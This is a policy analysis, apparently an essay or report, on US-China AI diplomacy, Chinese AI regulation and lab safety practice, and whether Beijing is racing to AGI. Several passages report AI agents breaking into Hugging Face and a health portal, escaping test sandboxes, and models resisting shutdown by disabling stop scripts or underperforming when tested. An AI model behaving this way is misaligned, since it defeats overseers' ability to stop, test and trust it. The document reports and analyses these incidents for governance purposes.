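China's preference for the UN is little evidence of whether it sincerely wants a worldwide limit or only wants to constrain America while avoiding limits on itself. A government that only wanted to constrain America would prefer the UN because it has many friends there and the rules are weak. But a government that wanted a worldwide limit might also start there, since a limit that binds only two countries leaves out everyone else. A detailed Chinese proposal for a limit would be much stronger evidence, but Beijing has not made one in any of these texts.

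### From Geneva to the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first talks specifically on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi had agreed the previous November. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

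When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

This commitment is the closest China has come on record to matching a Western act of restraint. The West moved first and China followed. But Beijing gave up almost nothing, because no leader wants a machine to take that decision away from him. Both armed forces can still use AI to interpret warnings, choose targets and advise commanders, and neither side offered the other a way to check compliance. The commitment shows that China can match a promise when it gives up little by doing so, but holding back frontier AI would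 mean giving up much more.

The next round of talks came in September 2026, under different officials. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China's Ministry of Commerce called the meeting the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was not the first AI dialogue between the two governments, since the Geneva talks came earlier.

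Discussing AI in the trade talks has advantages, because He Lifeng and Bessent meet often and have the authority to make deals. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop the AI discussions too, and either side might trade away a safety measure to get something else it wanted.

A few days later Xi and Trump confirmed the arrangement in Washington. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with another round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described both in almost the same words, but used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence". It also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the American term. The Chinese announcement does not include this agreement.

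The channel is meant to keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack by the other. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes both cases. If an agent like these got into a Chinese hospital or power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the US government had sent it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other.

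The governments put off deciding how incident reporting would work. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, Stan noted, although American negotiators had proposed an alert system for those that threaten national security. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need rules of its own obliging big AI developers to tell their government when something goes badly wrong. The two governments would also have to settle how bad an incident must be before one alerts the other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

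Two governments can maintain an incident channel while developing AI as fast as they can. Washington and Moscow had a hotline through most of the Cold War while both went on building missiles. But the way China used a channel could provide indirect evidence about whether it would reciprocate restraint. Suppose a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI agent and Beijing reported it promptly, before the Americans found out. Because the report would embarrass Beijing and reveal something about what Chinese models can do, it would show a willingness to cooperate that no summit statement can. A channel used only to complain about the other side's accidents would be much less useful.

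VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. He said China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation, but he still thought the talks could build some confidence. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also said Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was sure America was ahead. If Chan is right, American interest in talks could fade as China catches up, when a mutual limit would matter most.

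### What November produced

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest account yet of the dialogue's purpose. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the two governments were establishing a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The channel was therefore still unfinished seven weeks after the summit. Bessent also expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

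The exchange on testing is the most promising item in the bilateral record. A slowdown that depended on safety tests would require both sides to agree on which results are dangerous, and they can start working that out without agreeing to slow down. But Bessent was describing American expectations, and the Chinese announcement in September had mentioned only risks and benefits.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin released a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war, and none mentions AI (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but he did not say which guardrails.

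The next day Bessent announced something more definite, telling the American television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He called it a major achievement of the trip. But the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA pointed out, so the public has only Bessent's account of it.

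In the same interview he also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which is a much weaker requirement. If people must take part in every military decision, an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself may break the agreement. If they need only take part in launching a major operation, a general could approve an attack and then leave swarms of drones to choose their own targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI in order to make decisions faster than their enemies. He thought that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI.

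The military understanding covers more ground than the 2024 nuclear statement but is less well documented. Both governments published the nuclear statement. On military decisions, the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting includes only Xi's usual formula about human control. Xi may have agreed to everything Bessent described, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark for a specific promise. Chinese officials could settle the matter by repeating the promise in their own words.

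Bessent also said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. In the same interview he said that American limits on chips and on remote access to them were getting tighter. The American side therefore did not understand whatever Xi agreed to in Shenzhen as an agreement to slow down.

United Daily News reported that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. It is not yet clear whether it took place that day or what came of it. The experts who spoke to VOA beforehand expected little. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought a realistic aim was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

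### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 founding signatories joined in July 2026. Its three broad jobs in China's original proposal were to promote practical cooperation, help countries that lack AI skills and equipment, and coordinate rules and technical standards. The proposal did not give it the job of slowing frontier development.

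A suspicious reader will see the organisation as a rival to the UN. Chinese officials say that the UN should be the main channel, yet they have set up a separate body in which China is by far the strongest AI power. If members adopt Chinese models, train their officials in China and write their standards to fit those models, Beijing gains customers and votes. It could then cite the organisation as proof that it is doing its part on safety, and use it to resist rules it dislikes elsewhere.

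On a more charitable reading, the organisation does what many governments have asked for. Most countries have no frontier laboratory and worry more about being left out than about superintelligence. Xi's offer of 5,000 training places in the same month fits this reading, and so does the Chinese-led UN resolution of 2024, which the United States supported.

The two readings are compatible, because a country can win influence by giving useful help. The organisation's behaviour should gradually show which aim comes first. It mainly aims to build capacity if it concentrates on courses, computing facilities and shared data, but it is mainly a rival if its members start to vote as a bloc on AI at the UN or adopt standards that shut out American products.

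The answer hardly matters for reciprocity unless the United States joins. A limit on frontier AI has to bind the countries that build it, and the American government has said it rejects "a globalist scheme of control". The organisation can't produce a limit on its own, but it could one day help to spread one that the United States and China had already agreed, by getting other countries to refuse to host laboratories that wanted to escape it.

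### The same test for both countries

| Text or understanding | China | United States | Most demanding element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Encouragement to developers to be open about dangerous capabilities |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | Cooperation on safety science |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed | An ambition to propose risk thresholds |
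| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | One company at the summit | Several leading companies | No new model if the company cannot manage severe risks |
| UN resolutions, 2024 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Recommendations on safe AI and on skills |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Human control over the decision to use them |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Refused | Shared principles |
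| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Voluntary initiatives |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Talks, and warnings of serious incidents |
| Military understanding, 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Agreed | Human involvement in military decisions |

The American column has more signatures from 2024, when Biden was president. Since then Washington has refused to sign the Paris statement, voted against the UN panel and asked the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI, as Stan reported. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. The record contains no American promise to slow down that China could match.

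China has not agreed to limit itself in years of summits, but nobody has proposed a mutual limit to it either. This makes its summit record weaker evidence against reciprocity than is commonly argued. The record shows only how China behaves when other governments ask for very little. Learning much more would require seeing it accept or reject a serious offer.

The record also gives optimists little support. China keeps attending international talks, accepted the language of catastrophic risk early, and matched the Western position on nuclear decisions. But it has not promised to limit anything its laboratories want to do, so it has had no temptation to cheat. Whether China would keep its commitments on frontier AI therefore remains almost untested.

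## Chinese rules, company commitments and safety research

China has not promised other countries that it will hold back its AI laboratories, but it has regulated their products at home for more than three years. Those rules help to show whether Beijing could stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model. It very probably could, although the present rules barely apply to models that stay inside a laboratory. Voluntary action by Chinese companies and scientists helps to show whether anyone there wants restraint for fear of a catastrophe. Those who do are mostly scientists and policy advisers, while the companies that build the models mostly do what the rules require.

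### What a company must do before launch

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China has to do roughly the following:

1. Prepare its training data. The company must use lawful sources and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. If people label the data, it must give them clear rules and check samples of their work.
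2. Carry out a security assessment of the service.
3. File the service and its algorithm with the regulator.
4. Answer the regulator's questions. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works.
5. Keep watch after launch. The company must label AI-generated content, stop unlawful output, retrain the model so that it doesn't repeat it, and report the matter.

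The assessment and filing apply to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and a general chatbot plainly could.

The assessment is mostly a test of what the model will say. The current national standard for it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025. It builds on a technical document from February 2024, which requires the developer to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". When testers draw 1,000 of these questions at random, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

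These thresholds make sense for policing speech, where an occasional bad answer does limited harm, but not for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, where a single useful answer might be enough. An early draft did mention biological weapons and deception by AI as long-term risks, so some of the people involved were thinking beyond censorship.

Much of frontier development lies outside the Measures, which exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can train a far stronger model than any on sale and use it internally to design the next one without having to file anything. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that merely releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a public service. Inspectors can examine how a company trained a model, but usually only once it has put a service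 on the market.

Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI laboratories with an employee's access, so they could check during training whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold. China has no such rule and has not proposed one. American law doesn't require such evaluators either.

Beijing could nevertheless restrain its laboratories without a new law. In November 2020 its regulators halted the flotation of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest flotation in history. A government that could do that to one of the country's most powerful businesses can order a start-up to stop a training run. It can also influence companies by owning part of them. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups.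 Chinese developers told Graylin that they find the existing rules burdensome but follow them.

Checking whether every laboratory had obeyed would be harder. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American security think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful models. According to Graylin, they still train their best models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. Inspectors who visited only data centres in China would miss that training. Local officials might not be eager to report a promising laboratory for training too large a model, because their superiors judge them on jobs, tax revenue and innovation as well as social stability, and reporting it would damage their own records.

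Seven or ten companies are few enough for the Chinese government to watch closely, and it already knows who they are. The premise that Beijing can restrain its own laboratories is therefore one of the stronger parts of the case for reciprocity. But its power over these companies would be equally useful if it wanted them to go faster.

### The Safety Governance Framework, from 1.0 to 3.0

The Measures contain little about AI escaping human control. That subject appears in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, has issued every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration, which also checks chatbots for forbidden content, supervises the work.

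TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* already addressed loss of control, saying it could not rule out a future AI that would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces how the wording changed. Version 2.0, of September 2025, added that such a system might emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governing principles. In China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds its own models, called the change a "major leap".

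Version 2.0 also covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and gave regulators a scheme for grading risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, helped write it. Version 2.0 is not binding, but the paper treats it as a guide to how China's AI policy specialists think, and possibly to future standards and regulations.

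TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, says in its preface that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, with models that optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human foresight and control. Two years earlier, the same committee had treated runaway AI as a possibility it could not rule out, and it now describes one of the mechanisms as visible.

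The drafters also describe reported behaviour by models. Some refused to shut down and disabled the script that would have stopped them. Some noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last case closely matches the attack on Hugging Face in July, though the drafters name no company. They list this behaviour among the risks inherent in the models, which at least partly settles what Xi meant in Shanghai by "inherent" risks.

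This account of misbehaving AI is much more specific than anything in the leaders' speeches, and it would be familiar to a safety researcher in London or San Francisco. It is also second-hand, as the drafters attribute the cases to industry reports and mention no accident in a Chinese laboratory.

The framework covers many concerns besides loss of control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary that compares the three versions, points to sections on ideological security and "cognitive warfare", and to a principle that countries should not have to take sides. The drafters count foreign export controls, which can cut off supplies of chips and software, as a risk to AI *anquan*. Near the beginning, they call promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). A Chinese official could cite the framework to support stopping a dangerous experiment or getting more Nvidia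 chips.

It also has diplomatic uses. TC260 publishes the text in Chinese and English, and the day after its release a Foreign Ministry spokesman cited it when reporters asked about the American warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But its appendix on how to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, suggests it was not written only to impress foreigners. OhmyNews likens the appendix to a personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, must get a person's approval for risky actions, and loses its credentials when it is retired.

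Developers can ignore all of this without breaking the law. Zhao told The Indian Express that version 3.0 of the framework calls for developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to observe. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on China's AI rules, said the regime as a whole doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. By her account, relayed in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

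### From guidance to binding rules

Chinese guidance sometimes becomes law, and this has begun to happen for agents. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first in the world.

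Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report in which a standards body mapped eleven threats from AI agents and proposed eight new standards. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, which would enforce any new rule, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

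Other Chinese law on AI has changed little. China's revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, published at about the same time, mentioned frontier risks only briefly. The Wire China notes that the State Council has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023. In August 2026, a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

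Beijing seems to prefer narrow rules for existing products over a general law about what might come next. This approach suits AI agents, which millions of Chinese people can already use, but it is less suited to a slowdown, because a limit on frontier development would have to apply before the dangerous product existed.

### Pledges, red lines and a safety association

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, a trade body with close links to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their products and support research on frontier safety. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw the Chinese and Western industries moving closer together.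 But the Chinese companies did not promise in this pledge to stop developing a model if they couldn't manage its risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had made that promise at the Seoul summit.

A company can keep a promise to set up a safety team without doing much about catastrophic risk. In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety and gave it the same rank as Douyin, its Chinese video app. But TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a department that grew out of a data team and spends its time finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data.

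The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, is the clearest Chinese statement of when a developer should stop. It sets two kinds of threshold, called yellow lines and red lines. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses one should add safeguards and control who can use the model. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and a developer whose model crosses one should suspend development, deployment or both. The risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, deception by the model, self-replication and AI research beyond human control.

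The laboratory then tested leading models against these lines. It found that none crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line on cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line on persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that models also crossed it on biological and chemical risks. These results are more than a year old, and models' cyber abilities in particular have improved a great deal since.

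This framework is the closest any Chinese text on AI risk comes to a rule for a pause. A government that wanted to match Western restraint could turn its red lines into law. But the framework is voluntary, and other companies don't have to submit their models. Paul Triolo, Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal authority to demand a rival's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it would judge.

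The China AI Safety and Development Association, another candidate for the role of national tester, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that mainly represents Chinese specialists abroad. Its founders launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025 and describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Unlike the British institute, it is not responsible for testing frontier models at home, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new World AI Cooperation Organization would also take over the association's role abroad.

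Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute. He describes a division of labour in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tests, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. The arrangement has some official standing. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, chairs a standards working group on AI safety whose vice-chairs include people from the national cyber emergency centre and a police research institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting in March 2026. These people have access to regulators, and some of them share their Western counterparts' concerns.

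A few eminent Chinese scientists have gone further. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, signed a 2023 paper with Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and the Western AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The paper argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to pause it if the models showed worrying abilities. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how this concern began among elite scientists and then gained some support in policy circles. So China has a constituency for restraint, and it formed before the American pauses. It is unclear how often it prevails over the people responsible for growth.

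### What the laboratories do

China's safety record looks strongest in research papers. Concordia AI collects Chinese papers and preprints on frontier AI safety, including work on alignment, robustness, interpretability and dangerous capabilities. In an early report, it identified eleven key research groups. In 2025 Tse wrote that the number of such papers had more than doubled in a year. This growth shows that Chinese scientists are interested in these problems and can get funding to study them, but not that laboratories apply the results to the models they are about to release.

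Tests of the models are less encouraging. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found most of the coding models it examined lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests about biological weapons. Concordia AI also publishes results from its own tests of frontier models in *AI Safety in China*. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen several times over. One would expect the May result wherever companies work to satisfy a regulator who mainly checks whether a model refuses bad requests.

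Outside graders place Chinese companies near the bottom, though not far below some American ones. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), DeepSeek, Meta and xAI got a D, and Alibaba a D-minus. Z.ai and DeepSeek had received an F five months earlier. The institute cautioned then that it was grading self-regulation and openness, which count for less in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies are already subject to binding rules. The grades are therefore a better measure of what outsiders can see than of how dangerous a laboratory is.

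Many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Chinese law requires them to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and American law has no general duty of public disclosure either. Colville searched the companies' technical papers for accidents and found agents that had exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that had crashed internal systems. He found no admission that an agent had broken out of a properly secured environment or harmed another organisation.

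Z.ai briefly tried to be more open by publishing a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. It later took the list down and said that future findings would go through state databases. The episode suggests that Beijing can control its companies, but also that foreigners would struggle to check what goes on inside them.

GLM-5.3 is also the best example of restraint by a Chinese laboratory. By August 2026 the model was nearly as good at hacking as leading American ones, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed the release of its weights because of the cyber risk, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. The delay put Z.ai at a disadvantage, since it competes for developers by giving its models away. The delay was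 small and temporary, and it restrained release rather than development, but a leading Chinese company chose it for a reason unrelated to politically sensitive speech.

### Whether Framework 3.0 changes the picture

Much of this fits poorly with Graylin's account of Shanghai in July 2026, partly because of what he heard there about *anquan* and information control. He also found that the laboratories generally treated safety as compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. They were largely unconcerned with loss of control, though some safety institutes had begun to pay attention to it.

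Framework 3.0 came out two months later, but that doesn't mean Graylin's report is out of date. The Cyberspace Administration had already overseen frameworks with clauses on runaway AI in 2024 and 2025, and its policy on agents was two months old when he visited. If those documents had not changed what regulators enforced by July, a third framework will not do so by itself. Graylin spoke to a limited number of people and his account is impressionistic, but it describes daily practice, which a framework can't do.

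The changes between July and September were mostly outside the documents. The attack on Hugging Face became public during the Shanghai conference, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a British testing sandbox the following month. By early October DeepSeek had warned that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", in a paper co-written by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Together with the delay of GLM-5.3, this suggests that at least two or three laboratories now see misbehaving agents and cyberattacks as practical problems. That revises Graylin's finding, but such concern is still well short of the fear behind most Western calls for a pause, that a future model could escape human control altogether.

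His finding about compliance also leaves room for reciprocity. Laboratories that care about safety only because the state makes them would probably not slow down on their own when Anthropic does. But they would slow down if Beijing told them to, and they would have fewer convictions that might lead them to resist. Restraint in China therefore depends much more on the government than on the companies. The mandatory standard for agents will help show whether safety in Chinese regulation has come to mean more than information control. It will have if the standard requires developers to prove that they can stop a misbehaving agent and regulators reject products that fail.

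Several Chinese developers rejected the charge that they neglect safety. They told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would allow them more computing power, because a laboratory short of chips is likely to cut corners. The argument has some merit. Testing an agent properly means running it thousands of times in realistic settings, which uses chips that could be serving customers or training the next model.

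But the reply explains only part of the record. Publishing the results of completed tests and adopting a whistleblower policy take almost no computing power. American companies have far more chips and still had the worst known accidents of 2026. A laboratory with more chips might not use them for tests, since it would face the same competition as before. An offer of chips reserved for safety evaluation would show how much the shortage matters, but its supporters would have to explain how to stop laboratories from using the chips for training.

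According to The Korea Times, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the dangers Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks too. Huawei sells AI chips, so he has an interest in speed. But a state-affiliated think tank without that interest reached a related conclusion. It accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low policy priority because it considered such an escape unlikely soon.

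An analyst said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in May 2026 that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, but that officials had not made up their minds about it. Framework 3.0 fits that description, since it contains language that supports both caution and ambition. Kendra Schaefer, discussing open-weight releases on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's position. Based on Beijing's conduct over COVID-19, she also thinks it would keep what had happened to itself. Chinese laboratories might then slow down sharply without Western governments knowing why or whether the slowdown would last.

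## Is Beijing racing to AGI or following close behind?

Beijing could probably stop its AI laboratories, so much depends on what it wants from them. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports that when people tell him America can't slow down because China won't, many begin by admitting that they are not experts on China.

Experts disagree. Some think Beijing wants to use good-enough AI across the economy and can accept being a few months behind. Others think it wants AGI itself. On the evidence up to early December 2026, the first view is still mostly right about the state, while several companies do want AGI. Since the spring, the state has also moved some way towards pursuing AGI.

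### The case for a fast follower

In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology that speeds up many industries, rather than AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan, 2026). His Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes Chinese developers competing in other ways. They try to get more out of scarce chips, for example with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. They also give models away so that other people will build on them, and put AI into cars, phones, delivery drones and robots.

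Chan says that necessity partly explains the efficiency race, which makes the race weaker evidence of what China wants. A laboratory that can't get chips will work on efficiency whether or not its founder wants to build AGI. Beijing's push into robotics is better evidence, because no shortage forced it. Officials made "embodied AI", meaning AI in machines that act in the physical world, a priority of the latest five-year plan and a main target of a new $138 billion national venture fund.

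Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard call China's strategy "diffusion-forward", meaning that it prioritises spreading technology through the economy. Their working paper, summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, counts over 2,000 government funds that buy shares in favoured industries. For example, the city of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan into UBTECH, a Shenzhen robot maker, to bring it into the local car industry. UBTECH's plant there reportedly made its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. Local officials would have much less to show their superiors after six months of research into general intelligence.

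Much of this falls under the national "AI+" plan. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of at least 70% penetration for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and at least 90% by 2030, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* (2026). The plan aims for an economy and society built fully around AI by 2035. Baidu, which has an interest in reporting high adoption, claims that 81% of Chinese companies already use agents in their core work. China could probably meet the adoption targets with models well behind the frontier, provided they were cheap.

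In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke argued that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They added that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that it was unclear whether those leaders considered AGI desirable. They also saw no sign of a crash programme like the Manhattan Project.

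Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* explains why coming second might suit China. He thinks AI has no finish line and that any lead is brief, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. In his version of the stag hunt, America hunts the stag (superintelligence) alone, while China collects hares (everyday uses that bring benefits now). China's choice doesn't depend on what it expects America to do, as it would in the assurance game described earlier.

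### The case for a racer

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party treats frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment as two parts of one policy rather than as alternatives. In his account, deployment brings growth and political legitimacy now, while breakthroughs could eventually give China a general intelligence under its own control.

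Johnson cites official plans, speeches and programmes going back to 2017, when the State Council's AI plan already included theories of general AI. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted zones. The city of Beijing backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, with help from the science and education ministries, and in 2023 promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". Shanghai launched its own AGI programme the same month. Johnson thinks the AI+ plan then made a kind of applied AGI a benchmark of national modernisation.

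The record shows that parts of the Chinese state have paid for work on general intelligence for years, but it is weaker evidence of what the leaders intend. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018 but thinks the speech presupposed AGI ambitions. He calls the 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement". Someone who did not already expect to find AGI in those speeches could read them as ordinary calls to lead in an important technology.

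*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) warns that foreigners who watch only large language models may be watching the wrong route to AGI. In Wuhan, a state institute and Huawei are putting AI into local industry, while an institute led by Peking University builds a "social simulator", a virtual society with millions of simulated inhabitants. Officials could use it to test policies and watch for trouble. The developers hope that an AI acting in a real city, or a close copy of one, will learn somewhat as people do and develop into AGI. China's main science funding agency has supported this kind of simulation.

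If the Wuhan route worked, it would be a serious problem for any agreement that limited only giant training runs, because the work might continue below the limit. But the study mostly describes facilities, plans and the developers' own claims, not results. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities, and it would be easy to make the same mistake here. Hannas and colleagues also call AGI a goal of the national government. They support this by quoting DeepSeek's description of itself and citing their earlier work on Chinese research institutions, but these sources are better evidence about companies and scientists than about the leadership.

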